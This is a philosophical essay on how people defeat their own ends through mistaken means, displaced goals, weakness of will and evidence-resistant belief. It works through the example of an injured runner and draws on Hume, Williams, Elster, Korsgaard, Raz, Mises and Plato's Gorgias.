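# Irrational Action from Mistaken Ends and Mistaken Means

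## Ends, means and the ordinary mistake

People often defeat their own purposes. Philosophers have mostly studied one way this happens, weakness of will, in which a person knowingly does something other than what she sees would be best. But a person can also fail by her own standards without this conflict. In goal displacement, she pursues a secondary goal at the expense of the goal she adopted it to serve. In an evidence-resistant error, she keeps using a method that does not work, despite evidence that should have changed her mind. An ordinary error is more innocent than either, because the person acts on a false but reasonable belief and gives it up when she learns the facts. Philosophers discuss these failures as part of instrumental rationality, and psychologists discuss them in work on human error, habit and learning.

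### Ends, means and goals

In *Instrumental Rationality*, Jonathan Way counts people as instrumentally rational when they take necessary and effective means to their ends. Someone who decides to give up smoking but takes no steps towards it is not instrumentally rational.

An end is whatever an agent acts for. It may be an action, such as finishing a marathon, or a state of affairs, such as being healthy. Philosophers disagree about which state of mind determines a person's ends. Way reports that the traditional answer is desire. Many recent writers favor intention instead, because desires can conflict without any irrationality. A person can want to finish a paper tonight and also want to catch the last showing of a film, but it would be irrational for her to intend to do both. The choice between desire and intention matters when a person no longer plans around what she most wants.

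A means is anything an agent does that may help to bring the end about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) lists several ways of helping. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up, so it is a causal means. Playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata, so it is a constitutive means. Registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending it, and vaccination prevents an illness that might have spoiled the school year. A means can also be probabilistic, with only some chance of working. Most means to health are like that, so one painful morning after a run is only weak evidence that running was a bad idea.

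Finding constitutive means takes a different sort of thinking from finding causal ones. In an example from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979), a person who wants entertainment still has to decide what would make for an entertaining evening. She can get this wrong too, as can someone who thinks health consists in a low body weight. Such a mistake is about means only in a stretched sense, and is close to a mistake about the end.

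People seldom work on a large end directly. They adopt another goal because reaching it should serve that end. The goal they adopt is the secondary goal, and the end they adopted it for is the primary goal. These labels are relative, so running may be secondary to health but primary to a weekly distance goal.

Chains like this can fail even when each link looks sound. In Ryan Millsap's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenny has reason to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf is one way to bake a loaf, but it uses up all the flour, leaving none for the cake. Kenny fully achieves the goal of baking bread but ruins the display he wanted it for.

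### Five ways to run on a bad knee

A woman takes up running for her health and decides that twenty miles a week is a sensible amount. Some months later she injures a knee. Her physiotherapist says that she may run three gentle miles at a time, a few days a week, and should rest whenever the knee swells. She keeps running and the knee gets worse. What went wrong depends on facts that someone watching her run could not see.

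In one version, she picks what she thinks is a three-mile route, but the map's scale is misprinted and the route is five miles long. She notices the time, measures the route again and chooses a shorter one. In another, she runs a route of the right length but trips over a kerb. In a third, familiar to philosophers, her knee is swollen and she knows she ought to rest, but she goes out anyway because the evening is fine.

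The remaining versions are harder to classify. In the first, it is Sunday, she has logged sixteen miles, and she goes out to run the other four. She still cares more about her health than about anything else running could give her, but she is thinking about how to fit in four miles before dark. In the second, she has come to believe that running heals the knee. When it hurts more on Tuesday, she blames the cold, on Thursday her shoes, and the week after that the slope of the road.

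| Version | What she wants | What she believes | Where the fault lies | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misprinted map (ordinary error) | Health, by way of a three-mile run | The route is three miles long | In a false belief that she had good grounds to hold | An accurate measurement |
| Trip over the kerb (slip of execution) | Health, by way of a three-mile run | Nothing false about her aim or her plan | In the movement of her foot | More care, or a smoother pavement |
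| Fine evening (weakness of will) | Health, and also the pleasure of running now | Resting would be better | Between her judgement and her action | Self-control, or less temptation; she lacks no information |
| Sixteen miles on Sunday (goal displacement) | Health above all, but she plans around twenty miles | Twenty miles is the right amount; she no longer asks what for | In a secondary goal that has come loose from the primary one | Asking what the miles are for, and letting the answer change the target |
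| Running as a cure (evidence-resistant error) | Health, by way of a healed knee | Running heals the knee | In her handling of the evidence about the means | A test that leaves no room for excuses, such as two weeks of rest and a comparison she agrees to beforehand |

A real runner may well fit several rows of the table at once, or move between them within a week. The rows are still worth separating because a remedy for one does little for another. Better maps will not help the woman chasing twenty miles, and training in self-control may not help the woman who believes in her cure, since she may already have plenty of it.

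### Slips and mistakes

The misprinted map and the kerb both lead the runner to do something she did not mean to do, but she corrects the first mistake by changing her belief and the second by changing what she does. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this difference with a shopping list. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a detective follows a shopper and lists the contents of the basket. If the detective's list does not match the basket, he changes the list. The shopper's own list sets out what to buy, so if the basket does not match it, the shopper changes what is in the basket. The runner's belief about her route is like the detective's list, and has to match the road. Her plan to stay on her feet is like the shopper's list, so it needs no revision when she trips.

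In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason separates slips and lapses from mistakes by asking whether the person intended to act, whether the action went as planned, and whether the plan achieved what she wanted. If the action departed from the plan, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the action went as planned but missed the goal, it is probably a mistake. Reason's 1990 definition, quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, places mistakes in the judgements and inferences people use to choose an objective or specify the means to it. Goal displacement and belief in a false cure are both mistakes rather than slips or lapses, since each woman does exactly what she set out to do.

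Research on slips therefore does not cover them. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examines roughly a thousand incidents, two hundred from Norman's own collection, and excludes errors in setting goals and making decisions. One of its examples is close to the case of the runner on Sunday. A driver means to stop at the fish store, whose route is almost the same as the route home. At the turning, the familiar sequence takes over, and he arrives home without any fish. As with the runner, a strong habit has displaced a purpose, but the driver never adopted going home as his goal for the trip, and he sees the error as soon as he parks. Santiago Amaya's *Out of Habit* also describes slips as cases where a person acts with one intention and inadvertently does something else, such as writing last year's date on a cheque in January. The runner, by contrast, intentionally writes sixteen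 in her log, does the subtraction and laces her shoes.

In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Reason observes that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and can go unnoticed for long periods. A person who falls on the pavement knows it, but when an action matches its plan, nothing in the action prompts a second look. Even after the failure comes to light, people may disagree about what a better plan would have been.

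### Weakness of will

Donald Davidson gave the standard definition of weakness of will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Davidson's agent intentionally does one thing while believing that an alternative is open to her and judging that it would be better, all things considered. The woman who runs because the evening is fine meets these conditions. Plato's Socrates denied that anyone ever does, and philosophers have since asked how it is possible. A person can be weak-willed without losing control, as in J. L. Austin's example of a diner who calmly takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert when there is one for each guest.

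Richard Holton instead defines weakness of will as abandoning a resolution one made in order to withstand the temptation one now feels. Suppose the runner resolved on Monday to rest all week, expecting the good weather to tempt her. On Thursday she decides that rest is overrated, and runs. She may well be weak-willed by Holton's definition, but she is not by Davidson's, since when she runs she no longer judges that rest would be better. Davidson's definition distinguishes weakness from error more sharply, because an agent who is weak-willed in his sense already judges correctly which action is better.

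Amélie Rorty identified several points at which practical reasoning can fail, as Tappolet summarizes in *Weakness of Will*. An agent can commit herself to a general principle that violates her own wider ends, misread the particular situation, draw the wrong conclusion from her premises, or reach the right conclusion and fail to act on it. Only the last of these is weakness of will in the strict sense. The runner's rule of twenty miles a week, kept up on a swollen knee, seems to violate the runner's wider ends. The belief that the knee is getting better seems to be a misreading of the situation.

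### Displacement and a change of mind

Goal displacement needs the most care because it is similar to two other descriptions. If the woman with sixteen miles in her log stops at the door, judges that she ought to rest, and goes out anyway, she is weak-willed. In a pure case of goal displacement, she makes no such judgement. She reasons competently from the mileage but never thinks back to her health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a man's strongest desire is for health but he intends, out of habit, to smoke. He believes that he must light up in order to smoke, so he intends to light up. His two intentions fit each other but not his desire for health.

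The other possibility is that the woman has honestly changed her mind. Suppose that after a year she finds she loves running for itself, and would accept a ruined knee at sixty for ten more years on the hills. She started running for her health, but health is no longer her primary goal. She may be running the same four miles on the same Sunday, but she is not sacrificing a primary goal to a secondary one. Williams insists that a person's motives are not fixed. Deliberation can remove a desire or create one, for instance when someone imagines more vividly what getting her wish would be like.

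So a displaced goal must harm an end the agent holds now. The debate on weakness of will has a parallel condition. Tappolet holds that the judgement and the action must belong to the same time, because acting against last month's judgement shows only that the judgement has changed. For the runner, the difference would show in how she regards the damage to her knee. If she has changed her mind, she sees it as harm she agreed to accept, but if she is chasing her twenty miles and someone reminds her why she chose that number, she sees it as a loss of what she was running for.

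People sometimes revise their aims honestly, but they also do it to excuse what they were going to do anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison McIntyre argues that people who break a resolution and drop the judgement behind it at the same time typically do worse than those who give in knowing that they are acting against their judgement. We might also suspect a runner of making excuses if she decides she loves running hills just when her physiotherapist forbids it. There is probably no sharp point at which an excuse becomes a new end, though clear cases of each are easy to tell apart.

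### Hume's two senses and the bottle of petrol

The classical statement of where such faults lie is the philosopher David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argues that a passion, his word for a desire or emotion, can be called unreasonable in only two senses. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a person fears an intruder in an empty house. Or a person acting on the passion may choose means insufficient for the end because they misjudge causes and effects. Even then, he adds, "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment." His reason is that a passion does not represent anything. A belief is a kind of copy of the world and can be inaccurate, but anger, like thirst, is simply a state that a person is in.

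Hume says that his willing of a means is "only secondary", so he must become indifferent to it once he discovers that it does not produce the effect. The woman with the misprinted map behaves as he predicts. The woman who believes in her cure does not contradict him, because she never discovers that it does not work. The case of the twenty miles is a problem for his prediction, because the woman still wants the means after it has stopped serving her health, and she might still want it to some degree even if she realized this.

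Hume could answer that she has acquired a separate passion for mileage. This passion would involve no false judgement and so would not be contrary to reason, since he holds that it is not unreasonable to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's lesser good. On that reading, goal displacement is not an error but a new desire that happens to be bad for her knee. This answer fits the woman who has come to love running, but it fits the woman with the log less well. If asked, the woman with the log would still say that she runs twenty miles for her health, which is false. It is unclear, though, whether every displaced goal involves such a false belief, and Hume's psychology leaves little room for a goal that a person holds for the sake of another but that motivates her independently of it.

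Williams gives the best-known example of action on a false belief. A woman who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it. Her action fits her beliefs but defeats her end. Williams thinks it would be odd to say that she had a reason to drink the mixture, although she thought she had one. Yet her wish for gin and her belief about the bottle explain what she did, and they show that she acted rationally relative to that belief. Plato had already distinguished doing what seems best from doing what one wants.

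Williams notes that her desire can be described in two ways. If it is a desire to drink what is in this bottle, she has it only because of her false belief. If it is a desire for gin, the desire is sound, but she falsely believes that drinking from this bottle would satisfy it. The runner's case can also be described in two ways. We can say that she wants to get her miles in and would not want this if she saw what the miles were doing to her, or that she wants to be well and is wrong about how. Mistaken ends and mistaken means can be the same error under two descriptions, at least where the agent wanted the mistaken end for the sake of something else.

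So far the drinker is no worse than the woman with the map. If the label said gin and nothing smelled odd, most people would call the drinker unlucky. They would judge her differently if she coughed, blamed the tonic and poured a second glass. These cases raise the questions of when a mistake about ends or means makes an action irrational rather than merely unfortunate, and how such a mistake arises and then persists even as it harms the person making it.

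## When a mistake makes an action irrational

Philosophers have several tests for telling an irrational action from an unlucky one. By one test, an agent is irrational when her intentions and beliefs conflict. By another, she is also irrational when she ignores the evidence in forming her beliefs. Some philosophers add that she can be irrational without any false belief, if she is moved to do something other than what she judges best. The runner with the misprinted map is not irrational by any of these tests, but the tests give different results for the runner chasing twenty miles and the one who believes that running heals her knee.

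### Means-end coherence

Most recent discussions start from a conflict between attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is instrumentally incoherent when all of the following hold at the same moment:

- She intends to reach an end, E.
- She believes that she will reach E only if she now intends to take a means, M.
- She does not intend to take M.

A person is means-end incoherent when he intends an end and believes that some means is necessary for it, but does not intend to take that means. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, gives the example of a swimmer who intends to race tomorrow and believes that he must register online, but does not intend to register.

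The belief in the formula has to be narrow, or the formula would count coherent people as incoherent. If the belief covered any useful means, a traveler who intends to reach Alaska and knows that she could fly there would be incoherent for refusing to fly, even if she plans a cheaper trip by sea. If it covered everything that must happen for the end to be achieved, a dentist who intends to pull a tooth would have to intend the pain. She only has to intend to use her instruments, because the pain will come whether or not she intends it. And a new student who wants a doctorate need not intend today to file the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes.

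All three runners are coherent. The runner with the misprinted map intends to run three miles, believes the route is three miles long, and intends to run it. The woman with sixteen miles in her log intends to reach twenty by Sunday night, believes she must run four more miles today, and sets out to run. She would be incoherent if she kept the target but didn't run. The woman with the injured knee intends to heal it, believes that only running will heal it, and runs.

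Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* contrasts coherence among a person's attitudes with substantive rationality, which means responding to reasons, including evidence. We can tell that someone is incoherent without knowing her circumstances or whether her ends are any good. In an example adapted from Stephen Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this would take a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, but it does not follow that Jo has any reason to pick up a cleaver. Darwall wanted to criticize Jo's reasoning without granting that people can give themselves reasons for murder just by deciding on it. The drawback of testing only for coherence is that an agent can pass even if all her attitudes are mistaken.

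### Coherent about the miles, incoherent about the knee

The man who most wants to be healthy but smokes out of habit is coherent only locally, within a small group of his attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with global coherence, which covers everything a person wants, intends and believes. The runner on Sunday is in a similar position if she intends to stay healthy and still believes, on her physiotherapist's word, that she must rest her knee today to do so, but does not intend to rest. With health as E and rest as M, she is incoherent, although the same run made her coherent about her mileage.

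Brunero quotes Sergio Tenenbaum's rule for such conflicts. When a rational agent realizes that she cannot achieve all her ends together, she gives up at least one end from the smallest set that conflicts. For the runner, that set contains running twenty miles this week and keeping her knee healthy. But the rule does not yet apply if she is so absorbed in subtraction that she hasn't realized these ends conflict.

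The runner can also stay coherent in a less innocent way. She may believe, correctly, that one more run will not ruin her knee as long as she rests next week. Resting this Sunday is then not necessary for her health, so going out is not incoherent. The same is true the next Sunday, and the one after that. Brunero allows that a person can rationally put off forming an intention if she has good reason to trust herself to form it later. By the tenth Sunday the runner has little such reason, so her belief that she will rest next week is badly founded, but badly founded beliefs can still be coherent. The test probably misses many displaced goals in this way, because ends like health and friendship depend on many small actions and seldom on any one of them.

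Tenenbaum's own theory might imply that she is irrational, because it also covers means that are not strictly necessary. On his view, it is irrational to pursue an end while knowingly neglecting a means that would be enough to achieve it. Brunero thinks this view is too strong and has counterexamples.

### Wide and narrow scope

Now take a runner who really is incoherent. She intends to heal her knee and believes that it will heal only if she intends to rest, but she does not intend to rest. She can repair the conflict by forming the intention, by giving up on the knee, or by ceasing to believe that rest is necessary. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality leaves her free to choose among these repairs. The dispute concerns how much of the sentence the word "requires" governs:

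- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe that E depends on your intending M, you intend M.
- **Narrow scope:** If you intend E and believe that E depends on your intending M, then rationality requires you to intend M.

On the wide reading, the agent has to avoid a combination of attitudes, and she can do so by intending the means, giving up the end, or giving up the belief. On the narrow reading, she has to intend the means for as long as she keeps the end and the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* illustrates the difference with a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If people ought to do what rationality requires, the narrow reading implies that he ought to intend the murder. On the wide reading, he can comply by giving up his intention to stay in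 power. The woman with sixteen miles in her log can similarly drop her target, as a friend would advise.

Critics of the wide reading point out that the repairs do not seem equally rational. Giving up a belief about means just because one does not want to act on it looks worse than taking the means or giving up the end. The runner, for example, could end her conflict by persuading herself that her knee does not need rest and that running will heal it. She would then comply fully with the wide requirement, even though her new belief is false. Defenders can say that she has broken a separate requirement about evidence. That seems right, but in saying so they concede that coherence alone does not distinguish a good repair from a bad one.

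Another objection concerns ends that a person cannot change. Suppose the ruler cannot give up either his ambition or his belief about the rival. Then he can be coherent only by intending the murder. If he ought to be coherent, and people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, he ought to intend the murder after all. Michael Bratman replies that our reason to be coherent comes from our reason to govern ourselves, so we lose it when we can no longer revise an end. But someone who does not know she has lost this ability may still deliberate carefully and decide on the means, which looks like self-government. Other philosophers deny that people always ought to take the necessary means to what they ought to do.

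This dispute matters for advising the runner who is aiming for twenty miles, because a displaced goal can be very hard to give up. It doesn't affect whether she is irrational about her mileage, since she already complies with the requirement on either reading.

### Whether the beliefs fit the evidence

The social theorist Jon Elster sets three conditions for rational action, which together require more than coherence. The action must be the best way to satisfy the agent's desires, given her beliefs. Those beliefs must be the ones her evidence best supports. And she must have gathered neither too little nor too much evidence, given how much the decision matters to her and how much time, effort or money it would take to gather more.

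The woman with the misprinted map meets all of these conditions. Printed maps are usually accurate, and checking the scale of every map would be a waste of time. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss a similar case, due to John Broome, in which Lois eats fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois is not irrational, because she doesn't know it is there. Broome concludes that whether someone is rational depends only on what is in her mind. Others say that it depends on her reasons, but only on those that her evidence makes available to her. On either view, neither Lois nor the map reader is irrational. The case for calling the map reader irrational would be stronger if her physiotherapist had warned her that a fourth mile would put her in surgery, because she would then have had good reason to measure the route twice.

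The woman with the cure meets the condition on action, since running is the best thing to do if it heals the knee. She fails in her belief, and Elster's test and the test of coherence give different results about that belief. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a baseball fan who believes that the Orioles will win today because she overestimates the strength of her evidence. Her belief is not rational, but nothing in her mind conflicts with it, because she does not see how weak the evidence is. The runner who blames the cold, then her shoes, then the slope of the road may be in the same position. She would become incoherent only if she admitted to herself that the evidence was against the cure and still believed in it.

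She probably also fails the condition on gathering evidence, because she could rest for two weeks with little sacrifice and learn a lot. However, cold weather does stiffen joints and worn shoes do hurt, so any one of her excuses may be sensible on the day she makes it. Only the run of excuses is suspicious, and some theorists defend even long runs as sound reasoning from what the person already believed. Elster saw that nobody can calculate exactly when to stop looking for evidence, because a person does not know what further evidence is worth until she has it. His condition can identify gross negligence, but not the week in which the runner should have started to doubt.

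The woman trying to run twenty miles a week could be at fault in either her action or her belief. If she still believes that a swollen knee needs rest, the fault is in her action, because she wants health more than mileage and running is not the best way to satisfy her desires. If she instead still believes that twenty miles a week is good for her, the run makes sense given that belief, but she formed it before her injury and is at fault for not reconsidering it since. Elster's conditions set no standard for desires themselves, so if she now truly prefers the miles to her health, the conditions give us no grounds for criticizing her.

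### Practical failures without a false belief

In *Practical Unreason* (1993), Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that people can defeat their own ends without being ignorant of anything or failing to think something through. The paper deals with weakness of will, compulsion and similar failures. Some theories treat these as practical failures but not as failures of reason, for instance as a lack of autonomy. Most theories do treat them as failures of reason, but explain each one by ignorance, error, inattention or illogical reasoning, which could just as easily spoil theoretical thinking.

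Pettit and Smith object that these theories leave out what is practical about the failure. When people deliberate, they consider the features of their options, such as that a run would be pleasant or would hurt the knee, and judge which option is best. What they then do depends on their desires. When a person is functioning well, her desires follow her judgement, but a desire can keep its strength even after she has judged, correctly and with full attention, that she should not act on it. She already knows everything she needs to, so more information or better logic would not help her.

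The runner who goes out because the evening is fine fits this description exactly, but the map reader does not, since she was simply ignorant. The woman chasing twenty miles is harder to place. She seems inattentive at first, because she does not think of her knee as she works out how far she has to go. We could test this by reminding her. If her wish to run fades once she thinks about the knee, inattention was the only problem. If the wish stays as strong as before, it had already stopped following her judgement, and attention would not have been enough to stop her.

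Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, makes a similar distinction between a mistake and what she calls true practical irrationality. A woman who mistakes white vinegar for vodka and adds vermouth and olives to it only needs her facts corrected, because nothing is wrong with her will. According to Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Korsgaard had argued earlier that Hume's two ways of being unreasonable leave out a third. A person can fail to choose "obviously sufficient and readily available means" to her end, even though she recognizes that she has a reason to choose them.

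When a heroin addict says that taking the drug just this once will do him no harm, Korsgaard thinks that his addiction has usually weakened his control over what he does, and that he then invents the belief to hide this from himself. He would be like the woman with the vinegar if the addiction had instead clouded his judgement and he had then acted sensibly on a false belief. Korsgaard compares him to people who have nodded off and will not admit it, and to people who act on a hypnotist's suggestion and then make up a plausible reason. She reads one of Kant's examples in the same way, in which a man with gout reaches for a treat that his doctor would forbid and asks himself how anyone can be sure that health brings happiness.

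If Korsgaard is right, the belief that running heals knees may not be what keeps the runner running. She may have been unable to stop and adopted the belief later, in which case arguing with her about knees would probably do little good. One could test this by asking her on a wet morning, when she does not feel like going out, whether running heals knees. If she is less convinced then, the belief was probably an excuse.

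### The view that no action is irrational

The economist Ludwig von Mises rejects the distinction between rational and irrational action. Mises Daily's *What Do Austrians Mean by “Rational”?* sets out his position with quotations from his book *Human Action*. He considers "rational action" a redundant phrase because action always aims to satisfy some desire of the actor. In his view, anyone who calls an action irrational is judging it by values that the actor does not share. Mises accepts that people often choose bad means, but attributes this to "reasonable — although faulty — deliberation". He also counts what people do in anger or on impulse as action, since even then they give some weight to the drawbacks. He reserves the word "irrational" for responses to stimuli that a person's will does not control. On this view, the map reader and the woman with the cure both made errors about means,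 and the woman chasing twenty miles has shown by her action that on Sunday she wanted the miles.

Karl Popper held a view that sounds much the same, but he drew different conclusions. His rationality principle is that people act appropriately to their situation as they see it. He thought we can make sense of even a madman's actions if we know the aims the madman is obsessed with and the false theories he will not give up. But Popper did not think the principle was strictly true, and gave the counterexample of a flustered driver who keeps trying to park where there is no space. He recommended keeping it as a rule of method, because when an explanation of someone's behavior fails, we learn more by revising our picture of the person's situation than by deciding that they acted inappropriately. He also used "rational" in a separate sense, for a readiness to correct one's beliefs in response to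 criticism. The woman with the cure acts appropriately to the situation as she sees it but has very little of this readiness, so someone who accepts Popper's principle can still call her irrational.

Mises's claim about imported values does not fit the runner chasing twenty miles. Her physiotherapist criticizes the Sunday run on the grounds of her health, which the runner says she wants more than anything running could give her. Mises could answer that we learn what she wants from what she does. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, gives a reason to doubt this. If a man does not reach for the glass on his desk, and feels no conflict about leaving it there, then drinking from it is not his end. But most ends are more complicated and show up over time in a person's plans, feelings and regrets as well as in her actions. These can conflict on a particular day without her having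 given up the end. The runner still keeps her appointments with the physiotherapist and still worries about the stairs, which suggests that health is still one of her ends.

Korsgaard argues more generally that a principle can guide people only if they are able to violate it. Suppose nobody could fail to take what she believed to be the means to her ends. Then "You ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would be only a prediction that you would go if you understood what was at stake, like saying that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If she is not home, our prediction was wrong, but she has not reasoned badly. Nor does regularity make behavior rational. Korsgaard observes that even if people always cried and stamped their feet when criticized, nobody would think that reason required them to.

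This is a good argument against anyone who holds both that people automatically take the means to their ends and that they rationally ought to take them. Mises can avoid it by dropping the second claim and treating the first as a definition of action. But he would then have no standard for acting well, and we would still need a word for the difference between the woman who measures her route again and the woman who blames her shoes.

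The argument shows that a norm about means must allow for violations, but not that anyone has ever committed one. It also does not directly apply to the woman with the cure, because by Korsgaard's own distinction she has made a mistake, like the woman with the vinegar. However, Korsgaard describes weighing evidence as something that thinkers actively do, with rules of its own. If it must be possible to break a rule of action, it must also be possible to break a rule of evidence, and this runner seems to be breaking one.

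It is also hard to say exactly which norm people can break. Korsgaard follows Kant in holding that willing an end, unlike merely wishing for it, is setting oneself to take the means. But then we might say that someone who takes no steps never willed the end, and so has violated nothing. As Fix reports in *The Error Condition*, Douglas Lavin argues that there is a real conflict here. If being able to act consists partly in being able to follow a principle, it is hard to see how it could also consist partly in being able to violate it. Stephen Finlay's *Against All Reason?* is more skeptical, arguing that a norm about means must be one that people can violate and that we can reasonably expect them to follow, and that no version of it meets both criteria.

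In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008), Korsgaard goes much further and argues that nothing could require us to take the means to our ends unless reason also required us to have some ends. One can accept that norms must allow for error without accepting this further claim.

### Whether means need a norm of their own

Raz agrees that people who fail to pursue their own ends can be irrational, but doubts that they break any special rule about means. He thinks philosophers have conflated two different things under the name of instrumental rationality.

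A person's reasons for taking the means to an end come from the value of what the means would help bring about, whether or not she has made it her end. In one of Raz's examples, a mother who cares only about her career still has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old. Deciding to kill someone, however, does not give a person a reason to buy poison. Such reasons also last only as long as the plan has a fair chance of working. Once running harms a runner's knee, her health gives her no reason to run the last four miles, however determined she is to run twenty.

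The other is the fault in a person who does not act on her own decisions. Suppose a woman has decided to buy a car and knows that she must make an offer for it, but says that she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong with her, even if the car is a bad buy. Raz explains this as a failure to function properly as an agent. To function properly, people must be able to reach conclusions, stick to them, and re-examine them when appropriate. But they also need these abilities to choose their ends. A teacher may know that he ought to care about teaching well but be too self-indulgent to care. Or he may care about it but be too self-indulgent to write comments on his students' essays. He is weak-willed in both cases, although in the first he fails to adopt an end and in the second he fails to take a means to one.

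Raz also doesn't think that a person has a reason to change her attitudes just because they conflict. She can tell from a contradiction that at least one of her beliefs is false, but not which. He draws on Nomy Arpaly's point that reluctance to pursue an end is sometimes evidence against the end. If the runner notices herself dawdling over her laces on Sunday, her reluctance may reflect her situation better than her plan does.

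Raz's account fits both runners better than the coherence test does, because each has failed to re-examine something. The vices he lists include dogmatism and pig-headedness. But he admits that he has not specified these rational capacities in any detail. Until someone does, "re-examine when appropriate" does little to help us decide whether the runner should have doubted her cure after two painful weeks or after ten.

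### The twenty miles and the cure

| View | Chasing twenty miles | Running as a cure |
|---|---|---|
| Means-end coherence | Coherent about mileage; incoherent about health only if she believes that she must rest now | Coherent, unless she herself thinks that the evidence is against the cure |
| Elster's conditions | Irrational if she still puts health first; the fault may be in her action or in an old belief | Irrational in her belief, and probably in how little evidence she has sought |
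| Pettit and Smith | A practical failure if her wish to run survives a reminder; otherwise inattention | An error of belief |
| Mises | Not irrational; she pursued what she wanted that day | Not irrational; she chose a bad means |
| Raz | A failure to re-examine a target | A failure to re-examine a belief |

The disagreement about the cure is fairly shallow. Apart from Mises, who uses "irrational" in a different sense, these philosophers could all accept that the woman is handling her evidence badly. They differ over whether to call that a failure of practical reason or a failure of belief that has practical consequences. The coherence test does not conflict with Elster's conditions here, because it concerns how attitudes fit together, not whether the world supports them.

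Displacement is harder to judge, because whether the runner is irrational depends on facts about her that she may never have settled. If she still believes that her knee needs rest today, she is acting against her own belief. If she believes that twenty miles is good for her, she has neglected a belief. If she now loves the miles more than her health, she may have made no error. She would run the same four miles in each case, and since she has not asked herself why she runs them, she may not be able to say which description is true of her.

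## Being wrong about what one wants

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates tells Polus, a young admirer of tyrants, that tyrants hardly ever get what they want, even though nobody can stop them from doing as they like. The claim is surprising because people are usually the authority on what they want. If a man asks for tea and we bring him tea, it would be odd to say that he did not get what he wanted.

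### Tyrants who do nothing they want

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Polus, a young student of the orator Gorgias, admires orators because, like tyrants, they can kill, exile or rob anyone they please. Socrates replies that orators and tyrants have the least power of anyone in the city, since they do "literally nothing which they will, but only what they think best". Polus calls this monstrous and absurd.

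According to Brown and Shaw, in *Socrates and Coherent Desire*, Polus has by then committed himself to four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Power is the ability to do what one wants.
2. Doing what one wants is the same as doing what one thinks best.
3. Doing what one thinks best without intelligence is bad for the person who does it.
4. Power is good for whoever has it.

If doing what one wants is just doing what one thinks best, then power is the ability to do what one thinks best. But power was supposed to be good for whoever has it, and a fool with this ability will harm himself. Polus could respond by showing that orators are not fools. Socrates has just argued that they lack knowledge, comparing the orator to a cook who knows what people enjoy eating but not what is good for them, and Polus does not try to show otherwise. So Socrates sets out to show that wanting something is different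 from thinking it best.

Socrates starts with people who plainly do not want what they are doing. A patient swallows a painful medicine for the sake of health, and a merchant risks a sea voyage for the sake of wealth. Socrates generalizes that when someone does one thing for the sake of another, he wants the other thing. Polus then agrees that wisdom, health and wealth are good and their opposites bad, while sitting, running and sailing are neither in themselves. People do these neutral things for the sake of something good. Tyrants likewise kill and exile because they believe it will do them good. So a tyrant wants the good he expects from a killing, and he wants the killing only if it brings that good. If it harms him instead, he has done what he thought best but not what he wanted. Polus falls silent at this and agrees only when Socrates presses him.

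*Desire and Great Power in the Gorgias* separates the question of whether any such act is an effective means to its end from the question of whether the end is worth pursuing. A tyrant who exiles a rival to secure his throne is wrong about the means if the rival raises an army abroad, and wrong about the end if the throne is secure but does him no good. The merchant can fail in both ways too. Brown and Shaw point out that in other dialogues Socrates thinks wealth harms people who use it foolishly. A merchant who comes home rich may therefore still not have what he wanted, if he wanted the money in order to live well.

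Polus himself judges power by what a person gets out of using it, not just by whether he can do as he pleases. Socrates asks him to imagine a man in a crowded marketplace with a dagger under his arm, who can kill anyone he likes. Polus denies that this man has great power, because the city would certainly punish him.

### From what seems good to what is good

Many readers think that the argument cheats. Barney, in *Plato on the Desire for the Good*, distinguishes the Appearance thesis, that people desire what they take to be good, from the Reality thesis, that they can desire only what is in fact good. Socrates seems to start from the Appearance thesis and end with the Reality thesis. Barney sets out the steps using Archelaus, who murdered his way to the throne of Macedonia. In outline, they are:

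- Archelaus acts for his own good, so he wants to kill his enemies if that is better for him.
- He wants the killing if it benefits him, and does not want it if it doesn't.
- So if he kills them and is no better off, he has not done what he wants.

The trouble is in the middle step. Archelaus might happily agree that he does not want a killing that does him no good, meaning that he would lose interest in it if he came to think it useless. Socrates takes him to mean that if the killing is in fact useless, he does not want it now, whatever he thinks, but nothing Archelaus has agreed to commits him to that.

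In small matters, it seems harmless to say that people don't really want what they choose by mistake. Barney borrows an example from Gerasimos Santas, in which a diner wants pepper and reaches for the salt. We might call out "You don't really want that!", and the diner would probably thank us. Archelaus would not thank us for telling him the same, because his mistake involves a whole network of beliefs about what is worth having. Barney also asks what moves Archelaus to kill, if he does not want to. Whatever moves him does everything that a desire normally does, so refusing to call it a desire looks arbitrary. It is also unclear what his supposed desire for the real good contributes to his actions.

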